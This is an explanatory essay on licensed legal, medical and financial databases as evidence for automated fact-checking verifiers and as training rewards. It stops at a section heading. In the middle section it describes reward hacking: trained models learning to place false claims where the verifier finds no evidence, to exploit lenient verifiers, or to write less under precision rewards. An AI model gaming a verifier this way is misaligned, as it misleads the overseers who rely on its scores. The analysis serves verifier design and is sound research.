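# Licensed professional databases as evidence for automated verifiers

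## What a verifier is, and what these databases offer it

An automated verifier is a program, usually a language model with search tools, that judges whether a claim is true or whether a source supports it. Developers use verifiers to check the output of other AI systems, and some use the verdicts as a reward in training. The open web usually has the evidence for everyday facts. In law, medicine and finance, much of the evidence is in licensed databases, which are curated professional sources that customers can use only under a paid contract. Examples include Westlaw and Lexis for lawyers, UpToDate for physicians, and the company and market data that LSEG and FactSet sell to banks and investors. A verifier without the right source can only guess or abstain. The evidence gap is the share of claims that a verifier cannot judge soundly for this reason.

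The text of a court ruling may well be free online, but it doesn't show whether the ruling still stands as precedent, because the text stays the same when a higher court overrules it. This hardly matters for a famous case, since any search will show that *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 2022. Congress.gov also keeps a free list of overruled US Supreme Court decisions, from which *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) drew 149 opinions. It is harder to find out that another court limited a state appeals ruling last spring. Gao reports that US courts issue thousands of decisions a day, and a search engine may not rank the relevant one highly.

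Suppose instead that a verifier must check whether a patient with reduced kidney function can stay on 2,000 mg a day of metformin, a common diabetes drug. Kidney function is usually measured by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). The US label contraindicates metformin below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. For someone already on the drug whose eGFR drops below 45, the label advises the prescriber to weigh benefit against risk but gives no dose limit in milligrams. Some clinical guidelines do give one, but the verifier may miss them and find a page from before 2016, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began basing the cut-offs on eGFR instead of blood creatinine.

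US-listed companies file their annual reports publicly, so a company's revenue for a fiscal year is on the web. There are probably several figures, though, and the difficulty is working out which one a claim refers to. Microsoft's fiscal 2025 ended on 30 June 2025, so a news story about its revenue "in 2025" may refer to a different twelve months. A company that sells a division also often restates earlier years without it, which leaves two official figures for the same year.

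### From claim to verdict

Verifiers copy the routine of human fact-checkers. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) lists the steps: extract the statement, turn it into questions, obtain evidence, and reach a verdict. It also reports interviews in which most professional fact-checkers doubted that software would take over the last step in the foreseeable future. Language models have since taken over that step, at least in research. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe as decompose, search, verify, and traces it through systems that include FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore.

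Suppose an assistant writes that metformin is a usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, that generic versions exist, and that a patient with an eGFR of 40 can stay on 2,000 mg a day. The verifier splits this into three claims and writes a search query for each. If the query for the third claim omits the eGFR, it will return general dosing pages. Each search returns a handful of passages. A retrieval error occurs when the database contains the passage that would settle the claim but the search misses it. If the database doesn't contain that passage, the problem is coverage, which is the share of claims for which the database holds the deciding evidence.

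Checking a single claim can take several searches. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, SAFE made about 107 searches per response and VeriScore about 19, while their own system, which groups related claims and reuses evidence, needed about 3. More searches make verification slower even when web search is free, and they would also increase its cost with a vendor that charges by the query.

Next the verifier compares the claim with the passage, where small differences in wording can change the meaning. The grading scheme in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims and the quotations meant to support them, distinguishes several ways a claim can go beyond its source. A guideline's "may consider" can become "should", a recommendation for a subgroup can become one for everybody, or the claim can add a number that the quotation doesn't give. The last is a gap in the evidence,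 not an exaggeration. *CLAIMGATE* (Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues, 2026) constrains the model at this step by making it restate the claim as a plain rule, pick one of the retrieved rules, quote the deciding words, and mark the two rules as same, different or unrelated. Ordinary code then turns the mark into a verdict of supported, contradicted or not covered.

"Not covered" means that the rules found do not settle the claim, so the verifier abstains rather than calling it false. Passing a false claim is a false approval, and failing a true one is a false rejection. Zheng and colleagues measure something close to false approvals, the share of unsupported claims that a system labels supported. Working from memory, without search, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 69% of the unsupported claims in one benchmark as supported. An unsupported claim can still be true, so this figure overstates false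 approvals in the strict sense, but it suggests that models tend to approve claims when they have nothing to check them against.

### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a response, a reward function scores it, and training shifts the model towards responses that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Mathematics and code suit this because a program can check the answer. For factual prose, the verifier has to supply the score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses two verifier designs as representative baselines, which treat missing evidence in opposite ways.

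One comes from Meta. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, extract the claims in a response, check them against Google results, and compute

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·W

where T is the number of claims, F the number the verifier finds supported, and W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the later terms count. Those terms exist because models game the first one. Rewarded for precision alone, a model learns to write less, since one safe fact scores as well as fifty. Rewarded for detail as well, it can wander: asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version called him an immigration attorney and went on to recite correct facts about immigration law.

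The other, blunter design comes from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. The design scores a response 1 if nothing in the response contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise.

If a response makes ten true claims but web search can confirm only seven because the evidence for the rest is behind a paywall, Meta's formula gives it 7/11 on the first term instead of 10/11. The model learns to avoid true statements that the web cannot confirm. Under the binary rule, a false claim gets the full reward if the documents don't address it. If the verifier used a paid database well, it would therefore mostly correct false rejections under Meta's formula and false approvals under the binary rule.

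### What the databases add to free sources

Court opinions are in the public domain. The nonprofit behind CourtListener, a free library of case law, gathers them with about 200 programs that monitor court websites (Palin, 2026, *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*). Those copies at first lack the official volume and page numbers that lawyers use in citations, because the numbers don't exist until a publisher prints the book. Filings are harder to get because most federal ones are on PACER, the courts' own paywalled site (Geidner, 2026, *Why Law Dork's Chris Geidner Supports Free Law Project*).

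Commercial publishers add editorial work to the opinions. Westlaw has headnotes that summarise each point of law in a case, a subject classification called Key Numbers, and a citator called KeyCite. A citator reports whether a legal authority is still good law; Lexis has Shepard's and Bloomberg Law has BCite. Jenkins Law Library's *Federal Caselaw* explains that a citator traces a case's history through the courts, shows which later decisions overruled or limited it, and lists what else cites it. Emory Libraries' *Case Law and Citators* adds that free resources often lack a citator. The obvious reason is cost, since Gao writes that publishers hire large numbers of lawyers to read each day's decisions. Free Law Project's *CourtListener Librarian Guide* describes how to search CourtListener for every opinion that cites a given case, but a person or a model still has to read the results. The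 nonprofit planned to launch a free citator in 2026, according to Free Law Project's *Our 2025 Director's Letter*.

The citator is probably the most valuable part of the legal subscription for a verifier, but its signals are imprecise. Filevine (2026) criticizes citators for attaching their signals to whole opinions when lawyers rely on single holdings. Filevine sells a rival product, but the point is sound. A case can lose one holding and keep the rest, so a verifier that applies the warning to everything in the case will reject true claims.

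The opposite failure has already occurred in practice. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lexis+ AI presented *Casey*'s "undue burden" test as current law. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes *Casey* and that no court has overturned. A verifier that checked only whether *Reynolds* had been overturned would have approved the answer.

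Medicine's main product is the point-of-care reference, a clinical source written to answer questions during patient care. In UpToDate, physicians review the research on a topic, make recommendations, and grade each one by its strength and by the quality of the evidence. Drug entries list doses, interactions and adjustments for poor kidney function. Much of the underlying material is free, including FDA labels, guidance from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and journal abstracts. The subscription adds expert judgement of how this material fits together, along with the grades, which a verifier needs to tell "may consider" from "should". Another reference may reach a different judgement from the same studies, so a verifier with one subscription measures agreement with one publisher.

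Finance professionals use data feeds, which supply structured figures that software can query. A vendor maps each company's accounts onto a common template, so that revenue means roughly the same thing from one company to the next, and ties every figure to a fiscal period. Some feeds also record when a figure became public, which lets a user distinguish the original number from a later restatement. But a standardised revenue figure can differ from the one the company printed, so a claim that quotes the annual report correctly may fail when checked against the feed.

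### Three forms of access

Most products that connect a language model to such sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model to answer from. If a user asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model gets the case record along with the question, instead of relying on what it absorbed in training. A verifier works the same way but returns a verdict instead of an answer.

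Language models increasingly reach these databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for calling outside tools and data sources. LawNext's *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and CourtListener both connected to Anthropic's Claude through MCP on the same day in May 2026. Google Cloud (2026) has since announced CourtListener access inside its own legal product. MCP specifies how a model sends a request, but what the databases return varies a great deal, and that difference matters more to a verifier than the protocol does.

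Some connections return raw content. Anthropic's *FactSet AI-Ready Data* page lists 23 tools for data such as fundamentals, analysts' estimates, prices and ownership, and CourtListener's connector returns opinions and docket entries. The verifier reads the figure or passage and makes the comparison itself.

Other connections return the vendor's own AI answer. According to Thomson Reuters' *MCP Connector* guide, the tools for CoCounsel Legal, the company's AI product for lawyers, start a research run, report its progress, fetch the finished memo with links to Westlaw, and take follow-up questions. The guide directs users who want a specific document to the search box on Westlaw. Thomson Reuters (2026) announced in September that the connection was expanding, so there may now be more tools. A verifier that takes such a memo as evidence relies on a second language model, and Magesh and colleagues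 found that earlier tools of this kind hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The research is also slow, taking several minutes for a short report and 20 or more for a long one, while Meta's reward checks a whole response in under five seconds on average.

The remaining option is a fixed local collection, which the verifier searches without querying an outside service. Forcha and colleagues loaded 5,742 subsections of Florida and Texas statutes onto a desktop computer. Chen, Asai and colleagues saved up to ten web pages for each training question before training began. Searching a local collection is fast and repeatable, and sensitive material stays in-house. But once a legislature amends a statute, the saved copy is wrong. The copier also needs the right to make the copy, which is easy to get for statutes and much harder under a publisher's contract. Even with free statutes, Forcha and colleagues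 had to write 22 summaries of federal court holdings themselves, similar to those Westlaw's editors write.

### Correct and grounded

Magesh and colleagues separate two properties that people tend to conflate when they discuss "hallucination". A response is correct if it is factually right and relevant to the question. It is grounded if its key statements make valid reference to sources that support them. Their example is the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The statement is correct and grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right, and correct but ungrounded if it cites nothing. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case about police questioning, it is still correct but is misgrounded, because the source exists but does not support the statement.

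A verifier should pass the *Miranda* version if its job is to judge truth, but not if its job is to judge whether the citation holds up, which is what a lawyer about to file the brief would want to know. A statement can also match its source word for word and still be false because the source is out of date. Computer scientists would often call that statement grounded, since they use the word for fidelity to whatever documents the system retrieved. Magesh and colleagues use it in the lawyer's sense, which requires the source to be the governing authority.

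A subscription can give a verifier access to a court opinion or drug dose it would otherwise lack, but a sound verdict also requires the verifier to search well and read carefully, which access doesn't ensure. Most published tests measure products that answer questions, and a tool that gets a fifth of its answers wrong won't necessarily get a fifth of its verdicts wrong when it checks someone else's answers. The question is which errors paid access removes and which remain.

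## How missing and misread evidence turn into wrong verdicts

A simple model assigns a probability to each step behind a sound verdict: coverage, retrieval given coverage, and correct reading given retrieval. If the steps are independent of one another and of whether the claim is true, the chance that all three succeed is the product of their probabilities. The numbers in the example below are invented, though the 85% for retrieval is close to a real result. When Forcha and colleagues tested CLAIMGATE on claims about traffic stops, its search found the right rule for 105 of the 125 claims that had one, or 84%.

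### A worked example

Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 claims, 800 true and 200 false. The database holds the deciding evidence for 90% of them, or 900 claims, and the search finds that evidence 85% of the time, or for 765 claims (612 true, 153 false). The verifier misreads 5% of what it finds, so it rejects about 31 true claims and approves about 8 false ones. It finds nothing for the other 235 claims (188 true, 47 false), and the developer has to decide what verdict the verifier should give them.

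| Treatment of "not found" | False claims approved (of 200) | True claims rejected (of 800) | Claims without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 55 (27%) | 31 (4%) | 0 |
| Fail | 8 (4%) | 219 (27%) | 0 |
| Abstain | 8 (4%) | 31 (4%) | 235 |

The 55 false approvals under the passing rule comprise 20 claims outside the database, 27 that the search missed and 8 that the verifier misread. If a better subscription raised coverage to 100%, no claims would fall outside the database, but search and reading would be no better than before and would fail on some of the newly covered claims. The search would miss about 30 false claims and the verifier would misread 8 or 9, so about 19% of the 200 would still be approved. False rejections under the failing rule would also drop from 27% to 19%. Complete access would therefore remove less than a third of either type of error.

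A perfect search with the original coverage would lower the rate more, to 14.5%. That ranking depends on the invented numbers, though, and expanding coverage helps far more when coverage starts low. A verifier limited to free sources might cover only half the claims in a specialist field. Under the passing rule, it would approve about 60% of the false claims, and full coverage would lower that to the same 19%.

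The model also assumes that a failed search returns nothing, but real searches usually return something, and the verifier may base its verdict on that. CLAIMGATE abstained in 13 of the 20 cases where its search missed the right rule, and in the other seven it based its verdict on another rule. Finding the right passage doesn't guarantee the right verdict either. When Forcha and colleagues forced the correct rule into the results for every claim that had one, the number of true claims called false or false claims called true rose from 5 to 7, a difference that could be chance. In one of the original five errors, the verifier approved the claim that the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30 while quoting a rule that sets it at 15.

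### When false claims move to where the verifier finds nothing

Independence is a tolerable assumption for a fixed set of claims, but it is much less safe once the verdicts are used as a reward, because the model making the claims can learn which ones go unchecked. Suppose the model still makes 200 false claims in every 1,000, but now mostly on matters where the verifier rarely finds evidence. The verifier finds evidence for only 80 of them (40%) and misreads 4 of those. The other 120 come back as "not found". Under the passing rule, 124 of the 200 false claims pass, or 62%.

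Total approvals rise from about 824 to 893, so the average reward goes up even though the model is no more truthful. Under the failing rule, the same shift would leave only 4 false approvals.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in training, use a measure that makes the comparison easier. It is

J = 1 − (false approval rate) − (false rejection rate)

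and it equals the difference in average reward between a true claim and a false one. A verifier with no errors has J = 1, and one that can't tell true from false has J = 0. In the original example J is 0.69 under both the passing and the failing rule. In fact any fixed payment for "not found" gives 0.69, because true and false claims collect it equally often. After the shift, J drops to 0.34 under the passing rule but is 0.71 under the failing rule. So the choice of rule matters to this measure only when missing evidence goes together with falsehood. That fits the survey's main conclusion, which is that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can learn to trigger it.

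A test on a fixed set of claims would not reveal the problem. The robotics survey *No Free Checker* (2026) makes the general point that a verifier's accuracy on outputs nobody optimised against it overstates its value as a reward. Training logs would not reveal the problem either. Moya, Thornley and Lin prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) that if a verifier only accepts or rejects, the training record looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. Their proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but the difficulty doesn't depend on that assumption.

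A developer using a database can do slightly better by logging "not found" results separately. In the example, their count rises from 235 to 308. The rise is a warning sign, though the model might have started making true claims about obscure matters. To find out, somebody has to check a sample of those claims by other means. Moya and colleagues show how a training run can use such audits to reduce wrong answers without giving up correct ones.

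### What "not found" can mean

CourtListener's citation lookup tool returns the code 404 ("not found") when a citation isn't in the collection (Free Law Project, 2024). The code is the same whether a chatbot invented the case, the case is real but missing from the collection, or the case is there under another form of the citation. The tool corrects some variants, such as "US" for "U.S.", but it can't match official page numbers that CourtListener doesn't have yet.

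Lawyers often cite unpublished decisions by a Westlaw number such as "2022 WL 4637582". Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* points out that a reader without Westlaw may be unable to confirm that such a case exists. A subscriber can look up the number, and because Westlaw issues these numbers, one that returns nothing there is probably invented or mistyped.

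A careful checker looks for more evidence after a search finds nothing. Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented citations, quotes a court that looked up a suspicious case by its Westlaw number and found nothing. The court also searched the federal courts' filing system for the two parties, then noticed that the docket number had too few digits for that district and that no judge there had the initials in the citation. The docket number and initials were positive evidence that somebody had made the case up, whereas the searches had only failed to find it.

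Researchers who audit academic papers for invented references disagree on whether a failed search is enough to call a reference invented. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counts a reference as invented if a manual search finds no such paper. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 239 references with no match in a title search but treated them only as candidates, since gaps in the index or unusual formatting could also explain a miss. It called a reference invented only if repeated manual searches failed and some detail was demonstrably false. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, report that automated checkers also face limited database coverage and errors in extracting references from documents.

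When the claim is that a source exists, a failed search is some evidence against it, because an invented source has no entry to find. Suppose 200 of 1,000 citations are invented and a verifier finds 76.5% of the real ones, as in the main example. It finds nothing for 188 real citations and all 200 invented ones, so a citation it can't find is about as likely to be real as invented. If the verifier found 98% of the real ones, 93% of the citations it couldn't find would be invented. But if only 2% of all the citations were invented, even that verifier would be wrong about half the time if it treated every citation it couldn't find as invented.

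For most other claims, a "not found" result is much weaker evidence that the claim is false. A false statement about a drug dose still concerns a real drug, so whether the database has the dosing entry doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. In the main example, 80% of the claims that return "not found" are true, the same share as in the whole set.

### Passing, failing or abstaining

Passing a claim that no retrieved document contradicts is reasonable when the documents would usually contradict it if it were false. Chen, Asai and colleagues, who use a reward that passes such claims, discarded training prompts with fewer than three documents because sparse evidence is often not enough for a reliable check. Discarding those prompts is harder in specialist fields, where the reason to buy a database is that free evidence is sparse.

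The passing rule can also hide a checker's weakness. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) score one reference checker in two ways. It catches 82% of the bad references when its abstentions count as passes and 99% when they are left out. Either way, it wrongly flags 5% or 6% of valid references. Kim and colleagues developed the checker alongside their benchmark, so both scores are probably too high, but the difference between them comes from the scoring alone. The rates imply that the checker abstained on about 17% of the bad references and only 9% of the good ones, so evidence was missing more often for bad references even though nobody had trained a model against this checker.

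Failing a claim because no matching record was found makes sense when the collection should contain every relevant item, such as a state's current statutes or Westlaw's own numbers, or when the user needs a source for every statement, as a lawyer does before filing a brief. It works badly with partial collections. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 with access to three scholarly databases wrongly flagged 48% of valid references, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate more than tripled, to 43%, when it could call a lookup tool. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup returned nothing, though individual databases routinely lack real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when every source lacks it or when its details conflict with a record, and sending the rest to a person.

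That amounts to abstaining in the doubtful cases, which is the most defensible general choice because it doesn't turn missing evidence into a verdict. But in the example, it means 235 claims either go to human reviewers or give the trained model no signal. If those claims are left out of the score, the model also isn't penalized for a false claim when the verifier can't find the evidence.

A developer could instead give "not found" a partial reward, but would have to decide how large to make it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study rewards of this kind with small models in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one task, the model says whether a program is correct. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, and it receives a reward of r if the input works, which happens with probability p. If it says "correct", it receives b without any check. Comparing the average rewards suggests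 that the model will keep looking for bugs as long as p × r is greater than b, and will otherwise learn to say "correct" whether or not the program has a bug. Across seven conditions, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run that started above this threshold ended with the model bluffing most of the time.

In the worked example, a claim whose evidence the search finds passes 77% of the time (95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones). If a pass earns 1, "not found" should earn less than 0.77, or the model will do better by making claims that nobody can check. The passing rule gives "not found" a 1, which is above that limit. The 0.77 figure is only a rough guide, because it applies Bottman and Oblomkov's result to a setting they didn't test. They also found that the reward for the unchecked answer can be too low. When p × r was three times b, two code models called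 about half of the correct programs buggy. Meta's formula carries a similar risk because it gives no credit for unconfirmed claims.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers who have to err in one direction give too little credit rather than too much. This is because the models in its experiments learned to exploit generous verifiers, while strict ones mostly slowed learning. The models were small and the task was narrow. The paper also cites an experiment on school mathematics in which false rejections did more damage than false acceptances, but the errors in that experiment were random, so the model had nothing to exploit.

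### When the database itself is wrong

So far the model treats every database entry as correct. If an entry is wrong, the verifier can find it, read it correctly and still give the wrong verdict, with no reason to abstain. If 2% of the entries in the example are wrong, false rejections rise from about 31 to about 42, even under the abstaining rule.

An error in the database leads a verifier to accept a false claim only if the claim contains the same error. That may not be rare when the entry is out of date, because a model that learned an outdated dose from old documents will repeat it, and the verifier will accept it because it matches the entry.

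Gupta and Joshi list wrong reference answers among the main sources of verifier error and report that they affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used coding benchmark. Small omissions also cause errors. When Arunkumar and colleagues deleted a single rule from a verifier's copy of an access-control policy (the rules for what a software agent may do), the copy gave the wrong decision in 2% to 10% of all possible cases, depending on the rule. Only a comparison with the true policy could reveal the errors. For a licensed database, that means checking entries against the original statute, drug label or filing. A second database is a weaker check because its editors may have copied the same mistake.

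## Gaps, delays and errors in the databases themselves

Most audits of professional databases compare one product with another, because checking every entry against the original opinion, study or filing takes far longer. When two products disagree, one may lack the source or hold a wrong or outdated version of it. Neither may be wrong if courts or clinical trials conflict and the question is unsettled. A verifier has to distinguish these cases. If the source is missing, it should look elsewhere or abstain. If the entry is wrong, it should follow the original, and if the question is open, it should reject a claim that presents the answer as settled. The audits rarely separate these cases, so their headline figures are not error rates.

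### How often citators mislabel a case

Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published the main independent audit of citators in 2018. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), he took 73 decisions that the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit published in January 1984 and collected 357 later citations to them that Shepard's, KeyCite or BCite had marked as negative. He then read the later opinions and judged whether the labels were right.

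LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019), a review of Hellyer's study, reports that Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite all marked the citation as negative in only 53 of the 357 instances, or 15%. In 40 of those, they also agreed on the kind of negative treatment. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) gives Hellyer's overall failure rates as 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. A service failed if it omitted a negative citation, marked it as positive or neutral, or marked it as negative but described it wrongly.

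Shepard's 33% failure rate covers milder treatment as well as overruling, so it doesn't mean that Shepard's passes a third of overruled cases as good law. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, reused 239 of Hellyer's citations and tabulated the correct labels. For 132 citations, "distinguished" was an acceptable label, meaning that the later court found the facts different and left the earlier rule alone. Only 30 were in the most serious category, which includes overruling and reversal. If a citator uses "criticized" where Hellyer preferred "not followed", a verifier that only checks whether the case has been overruled will reach the same verdict.

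Some of the errors did matter. The US Supreme Court later overruled four of the cases in Hellyer's data. According to LLRX, each service mislabelled at least one of the citations involved, and one service labelled three of the four cases as something other than overruled. These mistakes also led to wrong labels on other citations. A citator also made the opposite error, marking as negative ten neutral mentions among the 239 citations that Demir and Canbaz reused. Such an error could make a verifier reject a sound case.

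Hellyer's sample includes only citations that at least one service flagged, so it can't show how many negative citations all three missed. It is also small and old, and comes from one court in one month.

According to LLRX, the omissions were mostly unpublished cases, which may matter less to lawyers, and the services' main weakness was in interpreting what a later court had done. A verifier can use the citator to find the later opinion and then read the opinion itself, though it may misread it. Demir and Canbaz gave language models the paragraphs that discuss the earlier case and asked them to label the citation. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable label from five broad categories 79% of the time. With 16 finer categories, the best result was 68%, from GPT-5-mini. Gemini recognised 21 of the 30 citations that invalidated the earlier case.

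Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the test was easier than a verifier's job because the researchers had already picked out the relevant paragraphs. The 79% doesn't show that a model beats a citator, since Hellyer counted omissions against the citators, while the models never had to find anything.

More recent comparisons are less informative. In June 2026 LexisNexis, which owns Shepard's, searched Westlaw for "admissibility of evidence" and compared the signals on the first 1,000 cases that both services held. *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) reports that KeyCite put its red flag, which marks a case as no longer good law, on 2.4% of them (24 cases) and that Shepard's put its own on 2.6% (26 cases). The company calls these rates nearly identical but doesn't say how many of the flagged cases were the same, so the two sets could overlap almost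 completely or not at all. The study also didn't check the signals against the opinions.

Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, is building an open benchmark for citators that may provide a better test. Its *Citator Annotation Updates* (2025) reports that by September 2025 volunteers had worked through more than 180 Supreme Court cases containing over 7,600 citations. The project aims to have every case read at least twice. Because the volunteers read the opinions themselves, they could find negative treatments that every commercial service has missed.

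### What legal databases hold and what their searches return

Another way to audit databases is to run the same search in several of them. Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, did this with Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext, and compared the top ten results. On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's results, and about 7% appeared in all six.

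Mart limited the searches by jurisdiction and assumed that all six companies held much the same published federal cases, so the differences come mainly from the search algorithms rather than from gaps in coverage. A case missing from one top ten was probably further down the list. A verifier that reads ten results and finds nothing on point therefore has little evidence about whether the database holds the answer, and it should at least reword the query before it abstains. The search engines have changed a great deal since 2017, so the exact percentages no longer describe any current product.

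Demir and Canbaz incidentally produced a rough measure of CourtListener's coverage. They needed the text of 329 later opinions from Hellyer's data, and in August 2025 they retrieved 239 of them (73%) from CourtListener. Some of the rest were not yet in the collection, and others had only a LexisNexis citation, which a free service often can't match to a case. The test doesn't measure what the paid services lack, because each of the 329 citations came from at least one of them.

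Paid databases are much less complete for state trial courts than for appeals courts. Trial judges decide many motions with a short order that no publisher collects, and the only copy may be on the local court's docket. A verifier checking whether a county judge in Texas denied a motion last month may find nothing in Westlaw or Lexis even though the order exists. Unpublished appellate opinions are easier to find, but the citators in Hellyer's study often failed to link them to the cases they discuss. Coverage of foreign law depends on the country and on which modules the customer has bought. A "not found" result therefore means much less for these materials than for a published federal appeals decision.

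### Which drug interactions a database lists

Hospitals license databases of drug interactions so that their software can warn a prescriber about a dangerous combination. A verifier could use one to check a claim that two drugs are safe together. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017) compared First DataBank, Micromedex and Multum in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*. Together, the three databases listed 8.6 million pairs of drugs, of which 79% were in only one database and 5% were in all three.

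The counting method explains some of this. The pairs are made up of "clinical drugs", which are counted separately for each strength and form of an ingredient, so one editorial decision can add or remove many pairs. For example, if an editor extends a warning about a tablet to the skin cream, that adds pairs for every strength of the cream.

The databases hardly differed on the most dangerous combinations. Fung and colleagues applied them to a set of real prescriptions, along with a US government list of highly significant interactions. Each product covered 99.8% or 99.9% of the alerts that the government list would have raised. In a similar test of free sources, Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider (2015), in *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, found that two public sources each covered about 60% of a list of 360 critical interactions. The studies used different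 lists, and one counted alerts while the other counted interactions, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain all of it. This is probably the clearest evidence in any of the audits that a paid database contains important information that free ones lack.

Later audits again find little overlap. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* (2022) compared three databases on the drugs that multiple sclerosis patients take, and *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (2024) compared three on six blood thinners. In the newest audit, *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026), Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues ran 130 prescriptions through two paid databases and the free site Drugs.com. The prescriptions came from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates and were written in the first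 half of 2023.

| Databases compared | Interactions listed by any | Listed by all three | Listed by only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DataBank, Micromedex, Multum (2017) | 8.6 million | 5% | 79% |
| Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ (2022) | 1,684 | 19% | 53% |
| Lexi-Interact, Pharmavista, MediQ (2024) | 2,496 | 13% | 64% |
| Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com (2026) | 1,143 | 9% | 70% |

Shareef and colleagues also compared the databases' advice on the 107 interactions that all three list. The severity ratings matched for 39. Micromedex rated 65 of the interactions major, while Lexicomp rated 17 major. For atorvastatin (a cholesterol drug) taken with dabigatran (a blood thinner), Micromedex rates the interaction major and advises avoiding the combination, while the other two rate it minor and advise no action. A verifier checking the claim "patients on dabigatran should avoid atorvastatin" would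 approve it if it used Micromedex and reject it if it used either of the others.

The researchers had to translate each vendor's terms into shared categories, and they warn that this could have created some of the disagreement. They also had no data on what happened to the patients, so they couldn't tell which database was right. The study of multiple sclerosis drugs suggests that vendors use the top of the severity scale differently. Stockley's rated 37% of its interactions as severe, while MediQ rated under 1% as severe. A verifier shouldn't assume that "severe" means the same thing in every database.

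One published figure overstates how much the databases disagree on severity. *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications*, which used 2019 data from a Bangkok hospital, reports that Micromedex and Drugs.com gave the same severity for only 37% of 1,285 drug pairs, but that total includes pairs that only one of them lists. Micromedex listed 724 and Drugs.com 1,122, so both must have listed 561, and they gave the same severity for 481 of those, or 86%. Fung and colleagues also found more agreement than disagreement on severity. The databases differ mostly over which interactions to list, and the evidence on severity is mixed.

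Vendors have a reason to leave interactions out, since Shareef and colleagues cite research in which clinicians ignored at least 90% of interaction alerts. In the test by Fung and colleagues, First DataBank would have raised 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions and Micromedex 145. When a pair of drugs is missing, the editors may have judged the interaction trivial or may never have looked at it. The database doesn't record which, so a verifier can't take a missing warning as proof that a combination is safe.

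### How quickly medical references take in new research

Banzi, Cinquini and Liberati (2011), in *Speed of updating online evidence based point of care summaries*, measured how long five point-of-care references took to cite new evidence. They collected 128 systematic reviews between April and December 2009, about half from the Cochrane Library and half from journals that screen new research for clinicians. Every month they checked whether each reference had cited each review in at least one chapter. After nine months, Dynamed had cited 87% of the reviews, and the other four had each cited less than half. EBM Guidelines cited the reviews it had not yet covered at about a fifth of Dynamed's rate, and Clinical Evidence did so at about 3% of Dynamed's rate.

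Staff of Essential Evidence Plus and its publisher, Wiley-Blackwell, replied that their product was deliberately selective. They had left out a review of CPAP, a breathing machine for sleep apnoea, because it supported what doctors already did and wouldn't change practice. Their objection is fair, because Banzi and colleagues measured citations, and a chapter can give correct advice without citing the latest review that supports it.

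A verifier can't tell from the chapter whether the editors considered a new review and set it aside or haven't got to it yet. The date of the last revision helps a little. If a claim rests on a trial that appeared after that date, the chapter can't refute it, and the verifier should look for the trial. But a recent date may only mean that somebody edited a different paragraph.

Updating is slow partly because it is expensive. *How Current Are Leading Evidence-Based Medical Textbooks?* (2012), which examined UpToDate, Dynamed and two others, notes that research appears at an unpredictable rate and that finding and appraising it takes a publisher a lot of time and money. Both studies are well over a decade old, and publishers now have software that could speed up the work, so the rankings may have changed.

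Rare diseases would test the databases harder than these audits do. A list of critical drug interactions or a sample of new systematic reviews favours common treatments, because researchers study those most. A database that covers nearly all of such a list may still be poor on a metabolic disorder with a few hundred known patients. A general reference may have one paragraph on that disorder, and the deciding evidence may be a handful of case reports.

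### When a financial database differs from the filing

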